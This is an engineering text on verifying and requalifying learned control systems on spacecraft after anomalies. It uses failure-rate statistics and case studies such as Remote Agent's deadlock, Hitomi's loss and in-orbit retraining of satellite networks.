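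The team also applied a monitor called BetterNet to the flight data. It predicts a network's performance from values inside the network and scores how unusual the situation is compared with simulated data. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the sensor left its target range. The unusualness score stayed low, so the flight resembled cases that the team had already simulated. This is a rare flight example of checking whether a network has entered untested conditions, but one test in familiar conditions does not show that the monitor would recognise unfamiliar ones.

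### What runs without a failure prove

If a system fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3 ÷ n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6 percent |
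| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent |

All 13 turns in LeLaR's two series succeeded. On this evidence alone, the network could fail in about one turn in five. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 successes in a row, which InnoCube would need 428 experiments to reach at seven turns each. If one turn failed, the number of turns needed would rise to about 4,700.

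The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that each is as likely to fail as a future turn, that the network and its limits stay the same, and that engineers notice every failure. The LeLaR series meet these conditions only partly. Seven of the 13 turns were the same 120-degree rotation from near rest, and all 13 took place on two days with the same wheels. If each series counted as one trial, the bound would be 78 percent. That is too high, because the wheels behaved differently from turn to turn, but 21 percent is probably too low for other kinds of turns.

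Space programmes do set failure-rate limits of 0.1 percent. Prokop and colleagues describe the automated system that can destroy a Falcon 9 rocket if it leaves its safe path. The system uses conventional software with fixed rules and is required to be 99.9 percent reliable, at 95 percent confidence. It flew in shadow mode 13 times before it took over in February 2017. Thirteen flights without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 21 percent, the same bound as for LeLaR's turns, so nearly all the evidence for 99.9 percent had to come from elsewhere. Prokop and colleagues do not explain how engineers demonstrated the figure.

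Simulation makes 3,000 runs affordable, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated satellite. If the simulator leaves out an effect, as LeLaR's did with the wheel delay, the real failure rate is roughly:

simulated rate + share of turns with the missing effect × failure rate when it occurs

Suppose simulation has shown that at most 0.1 percent of turns fail, but it omits an effect that occurs in 5 percent of real turns, and 40 percent of those turns fail. The real failure rate could be about 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 percent. More simulated runs would lower the 0.1 percent bound but not the 2 percent due to the missing effect. Repeating identical runs adds no information because the network is deterministic.

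### ispace's lunar landing

On 26 April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander that ran conventional software. The company's simulations had left out a cliff about 3 km high, at the rim of a crater on the lander's route. According to ispace (2023), the altitude measured by the lander's sensor rose sharply as it passed over the cliff, as it should have. But the measurement then differed from the onboard software's own estimate by more than the designers had expected, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

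The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second and estimated that it had reached the surface, but it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then presumably fell to the ground. NASA later identified at least four large pieces of debris near the planned landing site.

ispace had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The company names the change as a major contributing factor.

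The filter that rejected the sensor was a reasonable safeguard against a hardware fault, but two conditions with two levels each would have been enough to expose its weakness:

| Sensor | Gentle terrain | Steep terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Accept the reading | Accept the reading, despite the large residual |
| Faulty | Reject the reading | Reject the reading |

The lander failed in the upper right case. One simulation along the new route, with accurate terrain and a working sensor, would probably have revealed the failure. Running more simulations without the cliff would not have helped. For a learned system, a new landing site or target would be an equally good reason to review the simulated conditions, even if nobody had changed the network.

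### Simulations on the satellite itself

Some companies want a satellite to simulate its next actions before carrying them out, so that it can examine new combinations as they arise. Sedaro, an American simulation company, announced a first test of this in 2025. It claims that a processor on a satellite built by NOVI Space ran 150 simulations of the satellite's orbit, control system, flight software and power supply at more than 200 times real-time speed. The simulations were meant to predict the results of possible decisions.

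At that speed, one 90-minute orbit takes about 27 seconds to simulate, and 150 of them in sequence would take over an hour. This is fast enough to compare a few plans before the next pass but far too slow to search thousands of combinations, so that search would still have to run on the ground.

In August 2026 Sedaro and the defence company Shield AI announced a second test on a NOVI satellite. According to SatNews, the companies said Shield AI's Hivemind software managed imaging, battery charge, pointing and health checks over consecutive 24-hour periods. The satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and Sedaro's software had checked. In a separate evaluation, Sedaro's software raised the satellite's success rate in starting contacts through the Iridium network by 8 percentage points.

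Neither company has published data that would allow others to check these results. The report does not state how many commands the checker rejected, or whether it rejected any good ones, so the 189 accepted commands are weak evidence of the checker's quality. Even if all 189 worked as intended, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.6 percent, assuming the commands were independent. It is unclear how much of Hivemind's behaviour in this test came from training.

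An onboard simulator has an advantage over tests before launch because it can start from the satellite's current battery charge, attitude and rotation. But its model can leave out the same effects as a ground simulator's, so the ground team would have to keep comparing the onboard simulator's predictions with telemetry and correct the model on board.

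## Deciding when an anomaly requires new verification

After an anomaly, the ground team has to decide whether to keep using the learned system and whether the evidence gathered before launch still applies. The six questions below combine ideas from the cases and texts in this section. No space agency prescribes them in this form.

1. Is the spacecraft safe? If its power, rotation or communication is at risk, operators switch the learned system off first and investigate afterwards.
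2. Can engineers reproduce the event on the ground? If so, they can also test whether a remedy works.
3. Do they know the cause? Engineers sometimes find the cause of an event that they have never reproduced, and sometimes reproduce one that they can't explain.
4. Did the condition lie within the verified range, meaning the conditions that the earlier tests covered?
5. Has the hardware, the software, a limit or the mission's use of the system changed since those tests?
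6. Does the finding undermine an assumption behind the earlier evidence, such as how quickly the wheels respond?

The answers lead to different outcomes, and if several rows of the table apply, the team should follow the strictest.

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The spacecraft is at risk | Return to the conventional controller or a safe idle state |
| The cause is known, nothing has changed and the earlier evidence still holds | Continue, and keep a record of the event |
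| The cause is unknown, but a repeat would do little harm | Restrict use to situations where that remains true |
| The condition was outside the verified range, or a change affects one identifiable part of the evidence | Verify that part again, and restrict use until then |
| The network has changed, or an assumption behind most of the tests was wrong | Verify the whole system again, and fly the conventional controller meanwhile |

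A failure inside the verified range casts more doubt on the verification than one outside it. If a network was tested at rotation rates up to 5 degrees per second and fails at 9, the test results may still hold for everything the tests covered. If it fails at 3, the tests missed something, and engineers can't be sure how much else went undetected.

Three events on InnoCube would call for different responses. The turn that began at 6.16 degrees per second ended well but started outside the training range, so the team could either avoid such starts or simulate faster ones. The slow wheels made the predicted settling times unreliable but not the predicted pointing accuracy, so the team would need to verify only the settling times again. Tightening the safety limits after launch affected nearly all the earlier results, so the team would need to verify the whole system again.

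### Remote Agent's deadlock

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It received goals from the ground, planned how to achieve them, carried out the plans and diagnosed faults. It is a precedent for learned systems, although engineers wrote its models and rules by hand.

Bernard, Gamble and colleagues report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the experiment began at 11:04 on Monday 17 May, California time. At about 7:00 the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop as planned. The plan was stuck, although the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. Engineers sent simple commands to gather more information and then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70 percent of its objectives. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

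Two tasks in the plan-execution software had ended up waiting for each other, which programmers call a deadlock. It happened in four steps:

1. The first task checked a counter and found no new message from the second task, so it decided to sleep until one arrived.
2. Before it fell asleep, the second task sent a message.
3. The first task was not yet listening for messages, so it missed this one and went to sleep.
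4. The second task waited for a reply that never came.

This code lacked a critical section, a step that no other task can interrupt. The fix is to put both the check and the start of the wait inside one.

The team could diagnose the fault within a day partly because Remote Agent sent down a record of its own operation. The telemetry listed when planning started and finished, which plan steps were running, the state the software inferred for each device, and the messages its components exchanged. Regular "still alive" signals showed that the components were running. However, one ground display of the plan's progress could not handle missing data packets, so it gave the team some wrong information during the flight.

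JPL's 1999 press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* gives Remote Agent itself much of the credit for the diagnosis, reporting that it listed possible reasons for the fault. The technical account by Bernard and colleagues puts more weight on the information engineers requested. Either way, the team depended on data from inside the program, because the position of the engine switch alone would not have revealed a deadlock.

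### The argument for resuming

In about ten hours overnight, the team designed a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives, wrote a patch for the fault, and tested both on the ground. On Wednesday the managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the experiment but rejected the patch, because they did not think one night of testing was enough.

Bernard and colleagues give two arguments for flying with a known fault. The deadlock had never occurred on the ground, so it was unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared and tested a procedure that would achieve most of the objectives even if it did. A single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could also switch Remote Agent off entirely.

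JPL reports about 3,000 runs on the ground without the fault, which then appeared in the first flight. By the zero-failure bound, those runs would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent. That bound holds only if the flight resembles the tests, and the tests did not control the exact timing of the tasks, which mattered here.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. The flight had produced one deadlock in about 20 hours. If deadlocks came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next six hours would be:

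1 − e^(−6/20) ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent

The software had also run for more than 300 hours on a realistic ground system without a deadlock. Counting those hours as equivalent to flight gives:

1 − e^(−6/320) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percent

One event is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but the deadlock also gave the team reason to doubt the evidence from ground-test hours. The backup procedure was a better justification for the decision because it meant that a repeat would have lost them part of an experiment but not the spacecraft. The decision was therefore defensible whether the chance of a repeat was 2 percent or 26 percent.

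On Friday 21 May, Remote Agent flew for six hours and met the remaining objectives. A different fault occurred during the flight when a message about the ion engine was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent, leaving Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state. This did no harm, but the engineers had not found the cause by the time they wrote their report, and JPL's press release does not mention it. Meeting every objective was enough for a short demonstration, but before a longer mission, engineers would have needed to explain the lost message or at least restrict what Remote Agent could do with the engine.

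### Leaving a known fault in place

The managers' refusal of the patch matched how the Remote Agent team already worked. From January 1999, a board of senior project members had to approve every change to the software. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including 6 of the last 10. Each fix altered a program that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat those tests. On one of the most realistic test systems, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The board often preferred to leave a fault in the software and plan the flight so that nothing would trigger it.

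Similarly, a learned network with a known weakness at high rotation rates may be safer than a retrained one tested for only a few days, as long as operators can avoid those rates. The Deep Space 1 team could not control its trigger, the timing of the two tasks, so it also needed a backup procedure.

Remote Agent's planner is an example of partial reverification. Its original tests assumed that the probe would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take over an hour. The project had also shortened the main experiment from six days to two, which left less slack between activities and made planning harder. As a result, the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan.

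A new plan might be needed at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, and the engineers could not test them all. Instead, they identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments and found two more faults. They also estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times. The team accepted this risk and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed. Their method relied on knowing where the planner's behaviour would change, which is much harder to work out for a neural network.

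### What formal analysis showed

Model checking uses a program to explore every order in which a set of tasks could run, usually in a simplified model of the software. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe applying it twice to Remote Agent.

In 1997, researchers checked a different part of the plan-execution software from the one that later deadlocked in flight, and found five errors. One had the same pattern as the deadlock: a task checked for new events, found none, and could miss an event that arrived just before the task went to sleep. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section. After the study ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody ran the same analysis on it.

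The second study began on the afternoon of 21 May 1999, after the six-hour flight, so it played no part in the decision to resume. The group wanted to see whether it could find the fault without help from the people who had fixed it. Some members read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modeled those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock.

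This is impressive, but the group's members had heard that the failure involved an exchange between the planner and the plan-execution software, and they recognised the pattern from 1997. The weekend therefore showed mainly that model checking can quickly confirm a suspected timing fault. The 1997 study is better evidence that it can find unknown ones. That study also took more work, because building the model required about 12 person-weeks. Each check then took no more than 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states.

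Thousands of ordinary runs can repeat much the same timing, whereas a model checker explores unlikely orders of execution. In a learned system, model checking is useful for the conventional software that delivers the network's inputs, schedules its calculations and passes on its commands. The case also suggests that any team that has found a cause should search the rest of the software for the same mistake, including code written since the last review.

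### Hitomi's thruster settings

Hitomi was an X-ray astronomy satellite with conventional control software. Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched it on 17 February 2016 and lost it 38 days later. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to a wrong estimate of the satellite's rotation, followed by wrong settings for its thrusters.

The new thruster settings were uploaded on 28 February. Hitomi had just extended a long boom with instruments at the end, which changed its centre of mass and moments of inertia. JAXA and the company that supported its operations had also decided to adjust the settings to match the thrusters' actual performance. This task was not in the pre-launch plans, and nobody had rehearsed it. One software tool produced a table of 24 numbers, some of them negative, but a second tool required all positive values. The operator had used the tools before but was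 doing this job for the first time, without a manual, and left six numbers negative.

JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified figures. Suppose the satellite needs a push of 100 units in the negative direction about one axis. Thrusters 2 and 4 provide that push, and thrusters 1 and 3 push the other way.

| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct firing times | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
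| Times with the wrong sign | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After the software subtracts the lowest value from all four | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The subtraction normally saves fuel by cancelling thrusters that work against each other. With the wrong signs, it made the opposite pair fire, so a command to slow the satellite's rotation would speed it up.

A simulator was available, but the support company did not run the new settings through it. One operator asked another to do so, but only verbally, and did not make clear that the thruster settings needed verification. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the test had not been run. Neither organisation had defined how to confirm a test result before the next step. The missing check was a simulation of the satellite under thruster control, with a rule that nobody could upload the settings before seeing the result. When JAXA simulated the wrong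 settings after the loss, the simulated satellite spun faster and faster, so the same test in February would very probably have exposed the error.

The wrong settings did no visible harm for 27 days, while reaction wheels controlled the satellite. On 26 March, Hitomi's star tracker, a camera that measures attitude from the positions of stars, dropped out shortly after a turn, just as the software was re-estimating the gyroscopes' error. The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. From this, the software calculated that the stationary satellite was rotating and used the wheels to counter the rotation, which made the satellite spin. When the star tracker recovered, the software rejected its reading because it differed from the software's own attitude estimate by more than 1 degree. Software on ispace's lunar lander later rejected a working altimeter for a similar reason.

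The wheels eventually came close to their limit, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters. According to JAXA's reconstruction, the thrusters then made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

The Hitomi mission failed on several of the six questions. On 28 February, both the hardware and the software settings changed, which should have led to new verification of thruster control. On 26 March, telemetry at 05:49 showed a wrong attitude and low power, more than four hours before the thrusters took over. The satellite was no longer safe, but ground operators made no special response.

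The Hitomi case also shows that one of the outcomes, returning to a conventional backup, is safe only if the backup works. Hitomi's backup, a thruster-based safe mode, destroyed the satellite. If operators had noticed the rotation and ordered safe mode themselves, they would probably have lost the satellite earlier. Any change that affects the backup controller should therefore lead to new tests of the backup, even if the learned system is working perfectly. Backups need these tests more than most software does because they can go unused for long periods.

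JAXA later adopted a rule for changing attitude-control settings in orbit. Operators should normally use settings that engineers verified before launch, and may send others only after testing them in a simulator or by comparable means.

### What the European handbook and the software standards require

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for European space projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (November 2024) gives non-binding guidelines for software in criticality categories B, C and D. It excludes category A, which covers life-critical functions.

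ECSS acknowledges that its existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control programs but do not fit learning systems well. It still advises projects to follow them as far as they can, because complete verification of a learned model is usually not feasible. This leaves many decisions about requalification to individual teams. When ECSS wrote the handbook, ESA and other space agencies had not finalised standards for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own.

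The handbook's advice on monitoring is more specific. After a system enters service, the team can regularly compare its inputs with the test data and investigate any drift between them. ECSS points out that drift can matter even when every input stays within the tested range. Suppose a network fails in 0.1 percent of slow turns and 2 percent of fast ones, and 5 percent of the test turns were fast. If half the turns in flight are fast, the failure rate changes as follows:

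In testing: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.2 percent

In flight: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 1 percent

The failure rate is five times as high, although neither the network nor the range of conditions has changed. A check on individual inputs would miss this increase. The advice on drift includes no threshold. Under an ECSS rule of thumb for classifiers, an F1 score above 0.9 is very good, and a model below 0.8 should usually be discarded. That helps a team choose a model, but a classifier whose score falls from 0.97 to 0.91 in orbit would still count as very good, even though its shortfall from a perfect score has tripled.

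ECSS describes the conditions a system may operate in with an operational design domain, which lists each operating condition and its permitted values. Teams can compare their data with this list. If the mission definition changes and the team has to update its data, ECSS advises checking the data's quality again. It also warns that people tend to underestimate the work of maintaining learned models, and recommends considering this before choosing machine learning.

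The standards for conventional software have firmer rules about problem reports and changes. Under ECSS-E-ST-40, the European standard for software engineering, the maintainer must analyse the scope and criticality of a reported problem, reproduce or confirm it, and obtain approval for the chosen modification. ECSS-Q-ST-80, on software quality, requires new tests of the areas a modification affects. NASA's equivalent, NPR 7150.2, requires project managers to track software defects and run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. It also requires acceptance tests for uploaded data that affects how the software behaves, and such a rule would have covered Hitomi's thruster settings.

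These rules are a good minimum for learned systems, but they do not fully suit them. Engineers can often trace which parts of a conventional program a modification affects. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so there may be no unaffected part to leave out of the new tests. The rules also apply mainly to defects and modifications, whereas a learned system can become less reliable because the satellite encounters different conditions. These software standards also do not set a number of anomalies or a failure rate at which a project must repeat its verification, so the project has to choose a threshold.

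### Who makes the decision

On Deep Space 1, the Remote Agent team proposed how to continue, and the spacecraft's managers accepted half of the proposal and refused the other half. The developers understood the fault best, but the managers had more reason to worry about an untested patch because they were responsible for a probe that had an asteroid to visit two months later.

The Hitomi project's organisation made this kind of check difficult. The project manager was also responsible for the scientific results, and JAXA concluded that safety had received too little attention. It has since required different people to hold the two roles. The division of responsibility between JAXA and its support company was also unclear, so each could assume that the other had checked the settings.

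A project with a learned system can require one named person, outside the team that trained the network, to approve its return to use after an anomaly. That person needs access to the telemetry and simulation results, and the authority to refuse. A small university team with no one to spare could ask the satellite's operators, who already set safety limits and usually care more about keeping the satellite than about the experiment.

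### How strict the triggers should be

If every anomaly required full verification, a learned system might spend more time in testing than in use. One mission in ESA's public telemetry collection had about 8 anomalies a year. If each had required ten tests at the pace of Remote Agent's realistic test system, testing would have taken about 32 weeks a year. Many of those anomalies would have been unrelated to the controller. Such a rule may also discourage engineers from reporting small oddities, because each report would lead to about a month of testing.

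The opposite danger is that a team gets used to an anomaly because it has caused no harm so far. Before Hitomi was lost, its star trackers misbehaved 19 times in five weeks, including six times on 16 March. The control team worked around some of these events by putting the trackers on standby when the Earth blocked their view. It planned to adjust their settings after 26 March and continued with test observations in the meantime. It gave the safety staff at its institute no substantive report of the events. JAXA later concluded that four of the 19 had the same cause as the dropout on the last day: the tracker could see too few bright stars with its default settings. The first of the four was on 27 February and the last on 19 March, a week before the loss.

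Each of these events was weak evidence of danger, since the satellite had continued to work after all of them. But surviving 19 dropouts showed only that none had yet come at a time when it could do harm. The twentieth came at such a time, while the software was re-estimating the gyroscope error.

Restricting use is often the best response to this dilemma, because it disrupts the mission less than stopping and still limits the damage. JAXA could have allowed Hitomi to turn only when controllers could monitor the result through a ground station. This would have delayed some observations, since the main station had contact only five times a day and some observations required turns at other times. But in the first weeks JAXA was still testing the satellite's instruments, so a delay would have done little harm. JAXA itself judged that turning the satellite out of contact was premature.

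A team can also decide in advance how many repeats it will accept. Suppose its tests predict an average of one harmless dropout a month. If dropouts are independent, the chance of four or more in a month is:

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percent

A fourth dropout would therefore be a good reason to doubt the prediction and look for a cause, even if the first three did no harm. Hitomi had its fourth on 28 February, nearly four weeks before the spacecraft was lost. The number of unexplained events that operators accept should depend on how much harm a badly timed repeat could do. InnoCube can idle safely after a failed turn, so its operators could reasonably tolerate several, while a spacecraft about to dock should probably stop after the first.

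## Changing a learned system in orbit and verifying the new version

Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, and the network uses those weights for all its inputs. If engineers retest only the failed case, they won't detect any new faults that retraining has caused on other inputs.

Changing a weight to correct one command can also change commands that engineers wanted to keep. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its command is that weight multiplied by the pointing error. With a weight of 0.5, an error of 0.2 gives a command of 0.10. To raise that command to 0.14, engineers have to raise the weight to 0.7, which also raises the command for an error of 0.8 from 0.40 to 0.56.

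LeLaR has about 11,000 weights, so further training can correct its behavior in one situation while partly preserving it in others, but can't confine the change to that situation. Changing almost any weight changes the commands for almost every input, if only slightly, because LeLaR's units use a smooth function called SiLU, which gives zero only when its input is exactly zero or hugely negative. In some other networks, a unit switches off completely for certain inputs, and its weights then have no effect.

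*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this in DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. In a typical run, a single update of the weights changed the preferred move in about 10 percent of all game states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes such changes in states outside the batch of training data. The 10 percent figure does not apply directly to LeLaR, because DQN picks one move from a short list and a tiny change in the scores can flip its choice, while LeLaR's torque would shift only a little. But LeLaR's further training took up to 500,000 rounds of updates.

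Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that, without a guarantee obtained in advance, a team has to re-evaluate the whole model before using it in a safety-critical role. They add that this is often impractical because of cost, delay or missing training data.

### Checks on a new version

The missions in this section each report some of the following checks, but none reports all of them.

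| Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Old test set | A case that used to work now fails |
| New flight cases | The original fault is still there |
| Current limits | The network needs more torque or speed than operators allow |
| Timing on flight hardware | Commands arrive late |
| File integrity | The upload is damaged or incomplete |
| Shadow mode | The network receives wrongly connected inputs or gives extreme commands |
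| Short supervised trial | Errors grow once the network acts on its own results |
| Return to a stored version | The recovery procedure does not work |

Engineers should compare the old and new versions case by case on the old test set. If both versions fail in 10 of 200 simulated turns, the failure rate is unchanged, but eight of the new version's failures may be on turns that the old version completed. Engineers also need to keep some flight cases out of the training data for testing, because a network usually does well on cases it has trained on.

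A retrained network of the same size takes the same time to run because it performs the same number of multiplications. LeLaR's network takes about 38 milliseconds. Doubling the width of its hidden layers to 128 units would multiply the number of weights by about 3.5 and raise the running time to roughly 133 milliseconds. That would still fit easily into a one-second cycle, but the team would have to confirm the running time on the real processor.

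One flipped bit in the network's file can be harmless or disastrous. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 4-byte number, the flip can change it to 0.50000006 or to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum detects either change. The satellite should calculate it after storing the file and again each time it loads the network, because radiation can damage the file in between.

Shadow mode can also mislead engineers about LeLaR. The network takes the last wheel command as an input, and in shadow mode that command would come from the conventional controller. Odd outputs would therefore not necessarily mean that the network would steer badly if it were in control.

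### LeLaR's changed limits and further training

LeLaR originally consisted of one network for the reaction wheels and another for the magnetorquers. Only the wheel network flew on 30 October 2025, under limits that operators had introduced after its training. The team then trained it further to produce the version that flew the later turns. Djebko and colleagues give the conditions at each stage:

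| Condition | Original training | Flight of 30 October | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum wheel speed (rpm) | 16,400 | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 |
| Maximum torque (rpm per second) | 336 | 50 | 100 |
| Maximum rotation (degrees per second) | No limit | 20 | 20, with an extra penalty above 10 |
| Starting rotation (degrees per second) | 0 | Up to 2.3 | −5 to +5 |
| Magnetism left uncancelled | Up to 10 percent | About 24 percent on the worst axis | Up to 25 percent |

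The original network flew outside its training conditions in every row. The torque limit was 15 percent of the limit used in training, so all outputs above about 0.15 had the same effect. After settling, the network still kept all three axes within 0.7 degrees of the target for 276 seconds, by the satellite's estimate.

That is impressive, but it was only one turn, and by the zero-failure formula a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. The team also recognised that on a longer turn the network might rotate the satellite too fast, which would have made the safety cage shut it down.

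For the further training, the team changed the scoring rule. The original rule subtracted a penalty equal to the rotation rate. For rotation about one axis, the new penalty is:

penalty = 0.5 × rate² + 5 × (rate − 10)²

The second term applies only above 10 degrees per second. If both rules take the rate in degrees per second, as the threshold implies, the penalties compare as follows:

| Rotation rate | Original penalty | New penalty |
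|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 15 | 15 | 237.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 700 |

The penalty rises steeply above 10 degrees per second, as intended, but it also became smaller below 2 degrees per second. The team also increased the reward for accurate pointing and added a penalty for abrupt changes in the wheel commands, so that the network could not gain points by switching them rapidly between extremes. A network trained under this rule could behave differently even when the satellite is almost still, so testing only fast rotation would not be enough.

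Djebko and colleagues describe the training in detail, including a comparison with InnoCube that led them to raise the smallest simulated wheel torque from 0.010 to 0.015 millinewton-metres. They report that adding the new limits to the simulator did not noticeably harm the network's performance. But they describe no tests of the finished network before it flew, and the paper includes no pass mark, comparison of the two versions on the same turns, trial in shadow mode or check of the uploaded file. The simulated turns in the paper start from flight data, so the team ran them after the flights. The team may well have done other tests without publishing them, but readers can't judge the evidence operators used to accept the new version.

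Each of LeLaR's 105-kilobyte files contains the network's layout as well as its weights. InnoCube can store several of these files, so operators can return to an earlier version without a new upload. The original network would have been a poor fallback because it had never been trained with a rotation limit, and the satellite's conventional controller was the safer choice. Whenever operators tighten a limit, they need to check the stored versions against it as well as the active one.

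Stored versions are also easier to compare. One 15-minute experiment has room for seven turns, so the team could fly the same 120-degree turn several times with each network under the same limits. The published flights do not allow this comparison because the original network, which took 114 seconds to settle, had half as much torque available as the later version.

### Retraining on the ground

*Dauntless David*, a satellite carrier that the Italian company D-Orbit launched on 30 June 2021, has already received new weights from the ground. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes the carrier's WorldFloods software, which marks water, land and cloud in images. Its networks had been trained on calibrated, 10-metre-resolution images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites. The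 carrier's camera was uncalibrated and similar to a webcam, with a resolution of about 1 kilometre, and the tested network produced mostly random noise on its images.

The team first tried to make the two kinds of picture look more alike, without success. It then downloaded four pictures from the carrier, labelled them by hand and cut them into 5,048 overlapping tiles. It trained each network on three pictures and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each picture had been used for testing. Mixing tiles from all four would have put nearly identical scenes in both the training and test data, because the tiles overlap. Splitting the data by picture avoids this but still leaves only four independent scenes.

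Uploads had to stay under 500 kilobytes, so the team chose a small network and sent up its compressed weights. The updated network then mapped water in a new image in orbit. It did well overall, but it wrongly marked some areas as water in a corner where the camera darkened the image. The flight shows that a network can be updated in orbit this way, but not how accurate the new version was across many scenes.

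The team also had a ground computer similar to the one in orbit. When both ran a different, simpler WorldFloods model, their maps agreed on more than 99.99 percent of the area. The job took 913 seconds in orbit and 1,091 on the ground, so the ground test predicted the output well but the timing only roughly. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues argue that changing only the weights is relatively safe because the tested software around them stays the same. That reduces the risk of programming errors, but not the risk that the new weights give wrong answers.

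Persistence, Mission Control's satellite, follows the same route with regular retraining. Bonham-Carter and colleagues planned four checks on each new model before release:

1. The model must label at least 70 percent of test images correctly.
2. Engineers test it on a small set of images from another satellite with the same type of camera.
3. They simulate repeated retraining by adding the data in blocks and testing each version on the next block. Accuracy must level off above 70 percent.
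4. The model must run on representative hardware with the current flight software.

These checks are sensible, but the pass mark is low for an update. The model prepared before launch scored 86.9 percent on its test set, so a replacement could lose nearly 17 percentage points and still pass. Also requiring the new version to match the old one in each class would catch such a drop. The company also planned to compare the updated models in flight with others left unchanged after commissioning, which could show whether regular retraining is worth the effort.

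### Training on board with prepared data

A satellite can also carry its training data from launch. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2023) describes training a small classifier in orbit on another D-Orbit carrier. A fixed network reduced each image tile to 128 numbers, and the classifier used those numbers to decide whether the tile contained cloud. The classifier had 129 weights, one for each number and one constant.

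The training set contained 1,305 Sentinel-2 tiles, and each pass through it took as little as 0.091 seconds. On other tiles from the same collection, the classifier found 94.6 percent of the cloudy ones, and 96.7 percent of the tiles it labelled cloudy were actually cloudy.

Verification is easy here because the ground team has the same data and can repeat the training on Earth, then compare the result with the satellite's. All 129 weights would fit into 516 bytes, little enough to send down after every update. But the prepared data contain nothing new about the camera or conditions in orbit. Růžička and colleagues presented the cloud task as a demonstration and were mainly interested in its speed.

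### SpIRIT's adaptation with new images

SpIRIT, an Australian nanosatellite, trained on pictures that it had taken itself. Its original model labelled images as cloudy or clear and had learned from Sentinel-2 data. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, describe five steps:

1. The satellite took 128 usable images and ran the original model on them. It sent down the model's raw scores with the time and place of each image, but not the images themselves.
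2. On the ground, software looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around each location in a weather database. If the average exceeded 20 percent, it labelled the image cloudy. Where the points disagreed too much, the satellite sent a thumbnail and a person decided. Weather data supplied 101 labels and people supplied 27.
3. The team picked the ten images on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and sent up only their labels.
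4. The satellite adjusted the last layer of the model in five passes through those ten images. All earlier layers stayed fixed.
5. The satellite ran the new model on other images and sent down the scores. The team compared them with the original model's scores for the same images.

The satellite could send down about 1 megabyte a day, shared with other experiments. Sending down ten full images of 6 to 7 megabytes each would have taken at least two months, so it made sense to keep them on board. The saving on the uplink is less clear. The whole model has about 2.5 million weights, or about 10 megabytes, and would take 100 days to send up. But only the last layer changed, and in a standard model of this type with one output, that layer would be about 4 kilobytes.

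In the final comparison, the new model labelled 19 of 20 images correctly, up from 2 for the original. The original was a weak starting point, and adjusting its decision threshold alone raised its score to 8. Seventeen of the images were cloudy, so a program that always answered "cloudy" would have scored 17. The new model beat that score by recognising two of the three clear images. Two images picked at random would both have been clear only 1.6 percent of the time. The new model's one mistake was to give a clear image a cloud score of 1.000, so a check for low confidence would have missed it.

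The number of images labelled cloudy rose from 3 to 18 after the update, even though all ten training images were clear. This is surprising, because training only on clear images would normally push a model towards answering "clear". Nearly all the improvement came from cloudy images, which the update had not included. Joukhadar and colleagues do not explain this. The side effect was welcome here, but it shows that a small update can change how a model handles images unlike those in the update. A team should understand such a result before relying on the method.

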